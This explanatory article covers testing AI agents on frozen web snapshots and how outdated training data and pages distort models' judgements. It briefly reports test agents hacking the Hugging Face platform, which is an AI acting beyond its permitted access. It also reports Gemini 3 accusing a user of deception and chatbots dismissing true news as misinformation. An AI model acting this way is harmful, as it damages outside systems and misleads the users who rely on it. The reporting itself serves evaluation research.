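# Testing AI on a year-old copy of the internet, and how outdated information affects its judgements

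## What a frozen copy of the web is, and the four dates in every test

A frozen copy of the web, or *snapshot*, is a collection of web pages as they stood on or before one date. Evaluators, who measure what AI systems can do and how they behave, often have a system search and read a snapshot instead of the *live web*, which changes between test runs and which the system's own actions can affect. The practice goes back to the recorded web pages of 2017, and in October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an offline web for training its most advanced models. A system that reads a snapshot a year later is working from outdated evidence. It may assert things that are no longer true or reject things that have become true, and an evaluator who forgets how old the pages are can easily blame the system for the mistake.

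### The parts of a test

A *language model* is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. A model's parameters, a huge collection of numbers, store what it learned and normally stay fixed once training ends. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools over many steps. It runs a search, reads the results, opens a page, perhaps writes and runs some code, and uses what it finds to choose its next step. A *search tool* takes a query from the model and returns a list of matching pages, usually with an excerpt from each. A *sandbox* is a closed computing environment in which the agent can act without reaching outside systems.

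*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides a notation for this arrangement. At step *t* the agent has a history *h*ₜ, which contains everything it has observed and done so far, and it picks its next action *a*ₜ with probability π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ). For an agent built on a language model, π corresponds to the model's parameters. Information about the world can therefore enter an answer from the parameters, which hold what the model learned in training (called "memory" below), or from the history, which holds the instructions and whatever the tools have returned. Freezing the web changes only the history. Most problems with old snapshots arise because these two sources contain information of different ages.

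When the agent requests an address, a program outside the model looks it up in the store and returns the saved version of the page. The page's images, style sheets and scripts are separate files, so they have to come from the store too. Web archives do this by rewriting the addresses inside each page to point back to the archive, as *Collecting 16K archived web pages from 17 public web archives* (2019) describes. Without that step, a page from 2025 could load a box of headlines from 2026.

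*OWE-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark (a standard set of scored tasks) for long engineering jobs. The agent works in a sandbox with no network access. Its web tools run outside the sandbox, and every request includes a cutoff date that the agent never sees. The agent searches as usual and gets old results, with few exceptions. In an audit, 3 of 300 research-paper search sessions returned material that was too new or had no determinable date. *Leakage* is information from after the intended date that reaches the system and spoils the test.

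A snapshot is also much smaller than the web it came from. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the usual frozen snapshot as a small, hand-picked part of what an agent could have reached on the date in question. A failed search in a snapshot is therefore weak evidence that nobody had written about the subject. Freezing the pages also doesn't freeze how the search engine ranks them. In a matched comparison, the *OWE-Bench* snapshot slightly favored papers and software packages that became prominent only after the cutoff, about as much as live search does.

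Evaluators accept these drawbacks for three reasons. First, live search results vary with time, place and search provider, according to *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark for research that starts from images. Fixed pages make scores easier to repeat and compare. Second, a forecasting test on past events needs pages that don't reveal the outcome, because on the live web the AI could look up the answer. Third, an agent that touches only stored pages cannot harm real sites. This was part of OpenAI's motive for building an "offline world" of cached pages after its test agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

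### Four dates

Suppose an evaluator tests Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 5 December 2026, using a snapshot of the web from 5 December 2025. Four dates matter in this test.

- The *training cutoff* is the approximate date after which the model's training data contains little or nothing. For Fable 5.2 it is June 2026.
- The *snapshot date* is the date after which nobody added anything to the snapshot, here 5 December 2025.
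- The *stated date* is the date that the model receives as today's, through its instructions, the computer's clock or the documents it sees. The evaluator can set it to anything, or leave it out.
- The *actual date* is the real date of the run, 5 December 2026.

The training cutoff is the vaguest of the four dates. Companies usually publish only a month, and the training data may contain little about the last months before the cutoff, since people go on writing about an event long after it happens. Anthropic therefore publishes two dates for each model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. Both are June 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable date is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of the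 training data at July 2025. The training data presumably includes something about the five months in between, but not enough for the model to be reliable about them.

The stated date is the only one of the four that the evaluator can change by editing one line, and in the worked case every option has a drawback. If the instructions give 5 December 2025, the date matches the pages, but the model's memory extends about six months past it. If they give 5 December 2026, the date is true, but all search results stop a year earlier. If they give no date, the model has to estimate it from pages and memories that suggest different dates, and a clock left running in the sandbox may contradict both. These mismatches can lead to *test recognition*, a model's inference, right or wrong, that it is being tested and is not in real use.

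Stating a date also doesn't guarantee that the model will reason from it. In Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly gave the current date as 15 January 2026, but in the same answer denied that 2027 was next year before correcting itself. Futurism did not establish why, though training text from earlier years is a plausible cause.

Researchers can change the date without changing the evidence. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) keeps an agent's retrieved records unchanged and moves the reference date past a scheduled event, to see whether the agent's advice changes. A sensible adviser would interpret the same records differently once that date had passed. In one episode, the conversation resumes on 5 June, and two models with the same records and the same clock reading respond differently.

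### Which is newer, the memory or the web?

The training cutoff and the snapshot date both fall on or before the actual date. Either can come first, and their order determines what kind of conflict the model encounters.

If the cutoff precedes the snapshot, the web pages are newer than the model's training data, as with a chatbot that uses a search engine. Claude Opus 4.6, with training data up to August 2025, would be in this position in the worked case. Apple released the iPhone 17 in September 2025, so the model would have to learn of the release from the snapshot, which is recent enough to include pages about it.

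If the snapshot date is before the model's cutoff, the model's training data covers events that are missing from the snapshot. For example, the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in early January 2026. This was a month after the snapshot date and about five months before the cutoff of Fable 5.2, so that model's training data covers the capture. In the snapshot, Maduro is still in office, and searches return no reports of his capture.

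Whether the training cutoff or the snapshot comes first, neither source covers the time after the later of the two dates. Spain won the men's football World Cup in July 2026, after both dates in the worked case, so the model cannot learn this from either source.

A new model tested on a year-old snapshot usually gives the second order, in which the model's memory is newer than the pages. If the snapshot is exactly one year old, this happens with any model whose cutoff is less than a year before the test. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with a June cutoff, a lag of two to three months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a lag of nearly five months, by the dates in *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026). But a recently released model can have much older training data. The same compilation lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with a cutoff of January 2025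 and a release date of 19 May 2026, sixteen months later. On the day that model came out, a year-old snapshot would have been newer than its memory.

The published cutoffs of current models support the general point. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same cutoff month for all of the company's current models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives an exact day, and the model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives two dates. The table includes Opus 4.6 for contrast.

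| Model | Published cutoff | Position relative to a snapshot of 5 December 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | about six months later | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | nearly five months later | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains | about three months later, or over ten months earlier | Google DeepMind |
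| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | over three months earlier | Anthropic |

Gemini 3.8 Flash's training data is newer than the snapshot in some domains and much older in others, so both situations can occur within one test. According to Temso, a firm that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, Google has not published a training cutoff for its newer Gemini 4, so that model's cutoff can't be compared with the snapshot date.

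The order can reverse over time for a given model if the evaluator keeps updating the snapshot. If the evaluator always uses pages exactly one year old, GPT-6 Astra will be in the second order, with training data newer than the pages, until 30 April 2027. After that, the pages will be newer. If the evaluator instead keeps the December 2025 snapshot for years so that scores stay comparable, each new generation of models will have been trained on more information that the pages lack.

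### Stale memory and stale evidence

A *stale fact* is a statement that was true on the snapshot date or at the training cutoff but is false on the actual date. "Maduro is president of Venezuela" is an example. A stale fact can enter an answer from the model's parameters (*stale memory*) or from the snapshot's pages (*stale evidence*).

When a model relies on stale memory, it typically errs by rejecting something true. On the morning of Maduro's capture, Brian Barrett of *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it. The chatbot flatly denied that it had happened and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation had caused the confusion. Marcus recounts the exchange in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* and notes that reputable outlets had already reported the capture.

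In the worked case, by contrast, the model's training data is newer than the snapshot. Fable 5.2 has Maduro's capture in its training data, but every page it can find has him in office. If the model relies on the pages, it will state an outdated fact and may attach several good citations to it. If it answers from memory, it will be right for December 2026 but have no page to cite, and a grader who checks answers against the snapshot may well mark the answer as a fabrication.

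The remedies also differ. New information can correct a model's stale memory without retraining. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the standing instructions for that model, includes a notice that the company suspended access to two of its other models on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. According to the notice, the model has no other source for these events and should check for later news when it can search. Search is a more general remedy, but it doesn't always work. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also got the Maduro news wrong. When Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* questioned three chatbots in September 2026, Claude named the iPhone 17 series as the newest even with search switched on, although Apple had already announced the iPhone 18 Pro.

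Searching the same snapshot again doesn't correct stale evidence. It brings up more pages from 2025, and their agreement makes the stale fact look better supported. The correction has to come from outside the pages, through a newer snapshot, a plain statement of how old the pages are, or an *as-of question*, which names the date for which its answer is wanted. *VistaHop* puts such a date into any question whose answer may change. For example, "Was Maduro in office on 5 December 2025?" has the same answer whenever anyone runs the test. Switching to a newer model updates the model's memory but not the pages, so it lengthens the period on which the two disagree.

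The instruction "trust the search results over what you remember" can help or hurt, depending on the order of the dates. For Opus 4.6 in the worked case, it is good advice about anything that changed between August and December 2025. But it would make Fable 5.2 discard a correct memory of January 2026 in favor of a page written the month before. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the effect depends on the subject of the question.

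## Recorded and rebuilt websites, from 2017

Evaluators first froze websites so that they could run the same test twice. Early web agents clicked buttons and filled in forms, and an agent that had passed a test could fail it the next day if a shop moved its checkout button. The age of the pages hardly mattered, because the tasks didn't ask about current events. Storing pages has since spread to work where their age matters a great deal, such as OpenAI's offline web and forecasting from dated news archives.

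### From World of Bits to WebArena

In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on websites by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial, error and reward. This takes many attempts, and a live site may change between attempts. The researchers therefore saved the traffic between a browser and a site and used it as a repeatable offline approximation. The agents used a mouse and keyboard, as a person would.

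The project also produced MiniWoB, a set of exercises such as clicking a link or typing into a form. *Beyond Browsing* (2024) describes it as limited in complexity and realism, but an extended version from 2018, MiniWoB++, is still among the benchmarks in *LifeMem* (September 2026). *On the Evaluation of Intelligent Process Automation* (2020) took the idea of storing real pages further, with a dataset of 100 tasks, each with a video of a person doing it. For tasks that involved browsing, it stored one version of the page and treated it as current, as every snapshot test since has done.

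Mind2Web, from 2023, scaled this up to real sites such as Airbnb and Twitter. People demonstrated tasks on the sites, and the dataset keeps each page's HTML, the code that describes its content and structure. The agent reads this code and chooses what to click, type or select. The dataset stores only the pages on the demonstrator's route, so an agent that picks another sensible route soon reaches a page that nobody saved. A successor, Online-Mind2Web, returned to live websites and uses a language model to judge whether the agent succeeded.

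*WebArena* (2023) instead used *self-hosted sites*, which ran on the researchers' own machines. They combined open-source software of the kind that many real sites use with data from their real counterparts. The sites include a code repository, a discussion forum, a shop and a map. In one task, the agent finds Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plans an efficient route between them on the map, and writes the route into a file in the repository. A plain recording couldn't support the last step, because the file has to change.

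*WebArena* avoids live sites because they use CAPTCHAs (puzzles that keep out bots) and because their content and settings change without warning. But self-hosting is laborious, which limited *WebArena* to a handful of sites.

### Recording a site and playing it back

*Record and replay* saves every request a browser sends to a site, along with the response, and returns the saved response when it receives the same request again. Matching requests is difficult because many contain the time, a session number or another value that changes on every visit. An exact comparison then finds no match, and the page doesn't load correctly.

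Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Weblica*, a system from Apple, automated the solution:

1. An agent works through a task on the live site while a program saves all the traffic unfiltered.
2. The program plays the session back and lists the requests that have no match in the store. It compares them with the most similar recorded requests to see which parts changed.
3. From these differences the system writes rules for that site, which ignore the changing parts of addresses, headers and submitted data. It also makes up responses for requests that don't affect the task, such as visitor statistics.
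4. With the network cut off, the agent has to complete the task from the store. If it fails, Kar and colleagues discard the recording.

Suppose the recorded session included a search for tents. The request contains the word "tents", a session number and the time. The rule keeps the word and drops the other two, so the same search a year later returns the same results. But on a hotel site, the check-in date may look like a timestamp, and if the rule dropped it, the site would show the same rooms for any night. Recorded pages also still run their scripts. If a script reads the computer's clock, a page from December 2025 may display a calendar for December 2026, unless the evaluator sets the clock back.

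Kar and colleagues drew on a pool of tasks for 146,000 websites and kept 15,600 recorded environments. The final check makes the collection dependable but biases it toward sites that record cleanly and tasks the recording agent could already do.

Apple has since used the recordings to train a general-purpose agent. *MintAct* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same removal of timestamps and session numbers. Local pages appealed to the team because they have no network delays or bot detection, both of which disrupt training on the live web.

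### Imitating a site

Apple's other source of practice material is *synthetic sites*, which a coding agent writes from scratch. For each site, Kar and colleagues gave Claude Code a skill the site should exercise (such as picking a date), one of 1,160 kinds of website and one of 961 visual styles. When they didn't specify the kind of website and visual style, the sites looked alike. Claude Code wrote the pages, took screenshots and revised until the site and its tasks worked. The training set has 2,560 of these sites, with 44,227 tasks.

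One task is to find the stylist who specializes in children's cuts at Präzision Hair Studio, one of the invented businesses. The answer can't go out of date, and the model can get it only from the site. This avoids any conflict between the model's memory and the evidence, but it also means researchers can't use synthetic sites to study that conflict.

Training on recorded or synthetic websites carries over to live ones. An 8-billion-parameter model completed 28.6% of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web before this training, 35.3% after training on recorded sites, and 39.2% after training on synthetic sites. On a set of live shopping tasks, the model trained on recorded sites did slightly better than the one trained on synthetic sites, completing 35.8% against 34.2%. Part of each gain probably comes from a preliminary round in which the model imitated a larger one.

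In *WebAnything*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) try to build a copy of a specific real site that keeps the site's content and responds to new actions. Their system explores the site and collects three kinds of evidence: page structure and appearance, files such as images and fonts, and behavior. It stores behavior as triples (*o*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁) of what the browser showed before an action, the action, and what the browser showed afterward. The system can't access the site's server, so it has to infer from these triples what the server does, and then write local code with the same effects.

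A separate verifier that cannot edit the copy then tests a frozen version of it. If the evidence shows what should have happened and the copy does something else, the builder repairs the copy. If the evidence is inconclusive, the system checks the live site again.

The verifier seems useful. Xie and colleagues compared 229 pairs of reports from builder and verifier. The builder's checks had passed in 219, while the verifier found well-supported discrepancies in 39. However, they could strictly establish that both reports concerned the same version of the copy for only one pair. That copy, of a site called Stashmedia, had passed the builder's check of its files but still loaded images from outside. In a dated snapshot, this fault could cause leakage.

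By 9 October 2026, the collection had 244 sites and 12,984 tasks that agents had carried out and automatic checks had accepted. Of the 85 sites with construction records, 59 passed, 6 failed and 5 had no report. For the other 15, the source site blocked the system. The recorded cost of model calls averaged $2.63 per site, which is a lower bound because some calls had no price attached.

Xie and colleagues compared their *WebAnything* copies with WebHarbor, a set of mirrors that people build together with coding agents. Human judges who didn't know which copy was which found *WebAnything* closer to the original in 12 of 14 page states from five sites, and called the other two ties. But the WebHarbor copies passed 23 of 30 interaction tests and the *WebAnything* copies passed 19, so a screenshot comparison alone would have favored the copies that worked less well. Li and colleagues judge that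 researchers know how to check whether an environment runs correctly, but have studied much less how closely it matches the real thing.

No one has shown how to keep so many copies current, either. Xie and colleagues didn't test how well their copies match the original sites as those sites change, so for now each copy is a snapshot with its own capture date.

### Searching a fixed collection of documents

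For many questions an agent only needs to search, read and answer, so the evaluator can replace working websites with a *fixed document collection* and its own search index. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *UniACE* for BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. An earlier project, BrowseComp-Plus, had found that the answers to many of the original questions could no longer be found because pages had changed or disappeared.

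The local search tool reduces words to their stems, drops very common words and ranks documents with BM25, a standard formula that scores documents higher for containing the query's words, especially rare ones. It returns five documents by default. From a long document, it takes the stretch of up to 20,000 characters that contains the most query words. The same query therefore always returns the same text.

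Zhu and colleagues also converted live search tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool use. They downloaded the pages that the original dataset lists as sources for each answer, added pages from a simulated search for the same question, and mixed in irrelevant snippets as noise. A language model then condensed the page texts, and an index made them searchable. For a second benchmark, MultiAgentBench, they also built a store from the official reference sources. They ran the same models on the live web and on the stored pages, with these success rates:

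| Benchmark | Model | Live web | Stored pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL Web Search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

The table shows that a score on a search task depends on both the model and its sources. The difference does not measure the harm done by an unstable web, because the stores are small, tidy collections that contain the pages with the answers, which makes the right page easier to find. Zhu and colleagues also warn against a causal reading.

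For example, one BFCL question asks who, in April 2025, was the richest billionaire from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. The country is China, and the expected answer is Zhang Yiming, the co-founder of ByteDance. Even on the live web, the agent found a search excerpt based on an older ranking and named Zhong Shanshan instead. When Zhu and colleagues removed the excerpts and made the agent open pages, Forbes repeatedly blocked it. After 20 steps, the agent named Changpeng Zhao, the only candidate in an article it had managed to open.

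With the stored pages, the agent gave the expected answer and was marked correct. But it relied on a single-sentence record that places Zhang *second* on a wealth ranking, which doesn't support the answer on its own. Hand-picked pages can therefore make a weak inference look like successful research.

### Old layouts with the same facts

An old page can differ from a new one in design as well as in facts, and *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests only the design. It uses three sites built for the study: an encyclopedia with articles from Simple English Wikipedia, a news site with articles from Wikinews, and a shop with about 1.18 million products from Amazon. Each site has six interface versions, most of them modeled on a period of web design using pages in the Internet Archive. Some older versions put the search box at the bottom of the page or lack a table of contents. The fifth resembles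 a current site, with pop-up advertisements in the shop. The sixth is a minimal design, except in the shop, where it is the interface of an earlier research project.

*TimeWarp* uses the same articles, products and 231 goals in all six versions, which makes 1,386 tasks. An agent that fails on the oldest version and succeeds on the newest had trouble with the layout, because the facts are the same in both. *TimeWarp* therefore can't show whether an agent believes outdated information.

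People succeeded at 97.1% of the tasks on every version. The agents did far worse, and their success varied with the version. Some models received the page's code, others a plain screenshot, and others a screenshot with numbered marks on the buttons and links.

| Model | Input | Worst version | Best version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Marked screenshot | 2.6% | 21.4% | 18.8 |
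| Qwen3-VL 8B | Page code | 20.4% | 27.8% | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking | Marked screenshot | 1.3% | 12.3% | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Marked screenshot | 7.4% | 14.8% | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Plain screenshot | 8.1% | 10.7% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | Page code | 26.2% | 32.0% | 5.8 |

Changing the input for the same Qwen3-VL model more than doubled the spread. Ishmam and Marino attribute this to sites' appearance changing more over the years than their underlying code. A small spread can also reflect poor performance. With plain screenshots, Qwen3-VL varied by only one point because it failed nearly everything.

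When Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen3 4B on only the oldest version, its success rate was 23.0% on that version and fell with each later one, reaching 9.7% on the fifth, compared with 18.8% for the untrained model. When they trained it on the first five versions, it scored between 29.7% and 31.7% on all six, including the sixth, which it had not been trained on.

To do this with less manual work, they had people correct a plan for each task on one version. A stronger agent then carried out the plans on all six versions, and the smaller model learned from that agent's actions, reasoning and notes. This raised Qwen3 4B's overall score from 20.4% to 37.7%, but its scores still varied by about six points between versions.

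These were small open models, and most sites change much less in one year than between design eras, so the figures are not an estimate of how much a year-old layout lowers a leading model's performance today. They do give evaluators a reason to check whether an agent that fails on old pages had trouble with the information or with the layout.

### What a stored web leaves out

The most obvious gap is pages that nobody captured. A recording contains responses only to requests made during recording, so an agent that follows an unvisited link gets nothing. This looks the same as a dead link on a real site, so a sensible agent might conclude that the page no longer exists.

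Logins are even harder to reproduce, because the real server holds the accounts and checks the passwords. A replay can show the welcome page from the recorded session, but it can't check a new password.

Forms that change something raise a similar problem. If an agent cancels a booking, the next page should list one fewer booking, but a simple replay shows the old list. Kar and colleagues therefore used synthetic sites for such tasks. A reconstructed site can handle them if somebody has programmed the right behavior. In *WebAnything*'s copy of the travel site Ctrip, the documented repairs included making the site reject bad logins, save favorites and handle booking drafts.

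The evaluator also has to supply a search ranking, which can change the agent's answer. Another BFCL question asks for the spouse of the mayor of a fighter's hometown. The fighter is Jon Jones, and the answer key assumes his hometown is Rochester, New York. Live search results listed Endicott, where Jones was born, first, and the agent looked for the wrong mayor's spouse. In the offline run, the agent followed the steps the question writer intended and succeeded. It is debatable whether this makes the offline test fairer, since real users also face ambiguous hometowns.

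### The case for the live web, and its inconsistencies

*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) argues for testing on real sites. Simulated sites offer few designs and kinds of interaction, and stored copies restrict where an agent can go. Real sites have elaborate date pickers, pages that keep loading as the user scrolls, pop-up banners and content embedded from elsewhere. An agent that has succeeded only on simpler copies may fail on these features.

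But live tests have consistency problems too, which Akkil and colleagues documented in detail. Two annotators audited all 643 tasks of WebVoyager, a widely used 2024 benchmark that covers 15 live websites, and the team compared how developers had run it. They found 11 shortcomings. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates, many of which had passed, such as a request for a hotel in Bali in January 2024. One group of developers added eight months to every date, and many others didn't explain how they handled the dates. The choice of date affects a task's difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach it.

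An agent's location can also change what it sees on a website. The sports site ESPN shows ice hockey on its homepage only to visitors in some places, and sites in the European Union may put a cookie banner in the way. Most developers didn't report where they had run their agents. Some counted a CAPTCHA as a failure, and others didn't mention CAPTCHAs.

Developers also changed the test. The makers of the agent Browser Use removed 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. The makers of another agent, Skyvern, lowered the rating required in a cookie recipe task from five stars to 4.5. For Browser Use, people rechecked only the results that the automatic judge had marked as failures or unclear, so corrections could only raise the score. About 15% of the original tasks hardly needed the web, because a model could probably answer them from memory or with one simple search.

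Akkil and colleagues built a revised benchmark of 535 tasks, naming the required website in each and replacing fixed dates with relative ones, such as 20 days after the test. A person may solve CAPTCHAs, and the agent may retry only after an external problem such as an outage. Under these rules, two reviewers agreed on 95.9% of the results. OpenAI's Operator, an early web agent, succeeded on 68.6% of the tasks, while OpenAI had reported 87% on the original benchmark. The new set also replaces easy tasks with harder ones, so the gap doesn't measure how much the old score was inflated. Operator's results ranged from 100% on Apple's website to 35% on Booking.com.

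Relative dates work only while the site is live. In a recording of Booking.com, the agent would find rooms only for the nights that somebody searched for during the recording. The evaluator therefore has to keep the old dates in the task and tell the agent that they are still in the future.

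## Models that take the present for the past, from 2021

A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so its knowledge goes out of date just as a saved copy of a website does. It is also weakest on the last months before the cutoff. If a minister resigns two weeks before the cutoff, the training data will contain years of articles that call her the minister and only a few days' worth that report the resignation. Profiles of her successor and updated reference pages will appear too late to be included. The model will have learned the old fact from thousands of texts and the new one from perhaps a few dozen, so it may well keep giving the old one.

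### Early measurements

In the 2021 paper *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou and colleagues trained language models on text up to a certain date and tested them on later text. The models predicted the later text less well, and did worse the later it was written. Making the models larger didn't solve the problem, but updating them with new text helped. The same year, Chen, Wang and Wang published a dataset of questions whose correct answers depend on the date they ask about.

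A model can also learn both the old and the new answer and pick the wrong one. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the example of asking when, as of 2019, the Tokyo Olympics were due to take place. The right answer is 2020, but a model that has learned of the postponement may say 2021. Dhingra and colleagues showed in 2022 that models trained on text with dates attached can tie facts to particular times. A model therefore needs a date to choose among the answers it has learned, and if the question doesn't supply one, the model falls back on a default.

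### What year a model assumes

The default turns out to be roughly the end of the training data. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured it in two ways. One was to ask for the current year outright, in ten different wordings. The other used grammar. They gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and compared how probable it made a past-tense verb ("was", "were") and a present or future one ("is", "are", "will") as the next word. They repeated this for other years. The implied current year is the first year *y* for which

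*p*ᵧ(past) < *p*ᵧ(present or future).

Across 13 models that had been through only the main phase of training, that year differed from the training cutoff by about ten months on average. It was earlier than the cutoff year in eight models, the same in four and later in one. Having little training data from the last months before the cutoff would produce a lag like this, but van Adrichem and colleagues did not test that explanation.

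When a model is asked directly what year it is, its answer comes from the later training that teaches it to follow instructions. Before that training, the small open model OLMo2-1B gave years that averaged 2011 and varied by 15 years depending on the wording of the question. Afterwards, it said 2023 every time. When the researchers shifted all the years in the instruction data, the model's answer shifted with them.

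A model can also repeat the year it is given without changing its verb tenses to match. After some practice with instructions that gave a year, OLMo2-1B repeated that year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verb tenses matched it for only 1.7%. Larger models showed the same gap to varying degrees. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the year it had been given, but its tenses matched in only 53.3% of cases. The result suggests that a correct date in the instructions leaves some of the old assumptions in place, though it is unclear how much a model's verb tenses matter to its judgment of a news report.

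Models do not keep track of time, so one that has been in use for fourteen months assumes the same year as it did on its first day, unless its input indicates otherwise.

Models are also unreliable about when their own knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) dates a model's knowledge by questioning it about past news. Grok-4's answers stayed good through late 2024, but when asked directly, it gave its cutoff as November 2023. The cutoff dates that companies publish may also be a few months too early, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025).

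### Stale answers and rejected reports

A model with outdated knowledge may name Nicolás Maduro when a user asks who leads Venezuela, and the user can correct that answer. But if the user reports that the United States has captured Maduro and the model replies that this never happened, it has rejected the information that would have corrected it.

Most tests measure the loss of knowledge without separating two errors: accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy at judging real-world claims fell from 70.07% on claims from before 2024 to 48.74% on claims from 2025, but these figures count both errors together.

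*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) comes closer to separating them. It tested models on 3,629 questions about dated events, about half from before the models' cutoffs and half from after. Without help, the models correctly answered between 41% and 78% of the older questions and between 1.3% and 10% of the newer ones. The researchers then added a short passage written like a news report, which supported the true answer in some runs and a planted false one in others. They warned the models that the passage might be wrong and told them to give the answer they believed.

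On the newer events, models given a true passage answered correctly 72% to 87% of the time. So they can usually use information about events after their training data ends when it comes in a plain paragraph about an ordinary event. They have trouble with news that contradicts what they learned in training. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested how well models reason from a supplied premise. Without extra training, they scored 60% to 75% when the premise added something new, and close to the 50% baseline when it conflicted with what they had learned.

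Maduro's capture on 3 January 2026 produced both errors at once. A little before nine that morning, *Wired* put the same question to the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and to Perplexity, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Claude and Gemini answered correctly. ChatGPT flatly denied the capture, and Perplexity answered that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The statement about late 2025 was stale but accurate for its date, and the harm came from using it to dismiss a report about January.

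CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) argues against blaming the training cutoff for this. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. Nobody would have retrained the model in two days, so the article attributes the error to inconsistent decisions about when to search. That seems right about the immediate cause, but when ChatGPT didn't search, its wrong answer still came from outdated training data, which may also have made a search seem unnecessary.

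### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The best-known case of a model rejecting the date came in November 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, had access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November. The model kept answering that it was still 2024. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* reports that Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches, and that it accused him of trying to trick it.

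The model had no internet connection at that point. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that once the model could look things up, it accepted the date, expressed astonishment and apologized. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, a single search was enough.

The previous model had made a similar mistake. Months earlier, a programmer had posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* on Google's developer forum, after the model blamed 2025 dates in a file on a faulty computer clock. Search didn't completely fix the problem in Gemini 3. The essay *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes that model's visible reasoning in February 2026, with search on. Asked who leads the Department of War, the model found pages from 2026 that mentioned a second Trump term and reasoned, "That screams alternate reality or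 satire to me." It then gave the correct answer, Pete Hegseth. In other queries, it treated the names of real AI models as speculation or considered whether it was in a test.

The essay concludes that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer but first spent a lot of time and computation on imagined scenarios. An evaluator who scored only the final answers would have missed the problem. The disbelief can also affect the model's work when the task isn't a factual question. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer who covers recent AI events asked the model to edit a draft, and in its reasoning, the model treated the nonfiction as fiction set in 2025.

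### Why surprising news fares worst

Bayes' rule shows why the most unexpected events suffer most. It says how a report should change the odds that an event happened:

odds after the report = odds before it × (probability of the report if the event happened ÷ probability of the report if it didn't).

Suppose a report is 99 times as likely to appear if an event happened as if it didn't. The conclusion it supports still depends heavily on how likely the event seemed beforehand.

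| Probability before any report | After one report | After two independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |

Language models don't necessarily do this calculation, but a model that weighs a report against its expectations will behave similarly. It will accept a report that a company has released a new phone but discount one that a president has been captured. This is a drawback in a source of news, because the reports it discounts are the ones that depart furthest from the past.

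Assuming the wrong date makes this worse. Suppose a country's leader has a 1% chance of leaving office in any month. A model that assumes one month has passed since its training puts the chance of a change at 1%. The version of ChatGPT in *Wired*'s test had a cutoff of September 2024, about 16 months before the capture, and over 16 months the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. By the table, getting the elapsed time wrong lowers confidence in a report of the change from the 95% it deserves to about 50%. These figures are for an ordinary change of leader, and the starting probability of capture by a foreign army would be much lower.

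The second column of results matters for the Gemini 3 case. A second report carries full weight only if it is independent of the first, and Karpathy supplied all the articles and screenshots he showed the model. If he was lying, they were all fake. On that reading, showing the model more of them added almost nothing, while a search that the model ran itself was a separate source.

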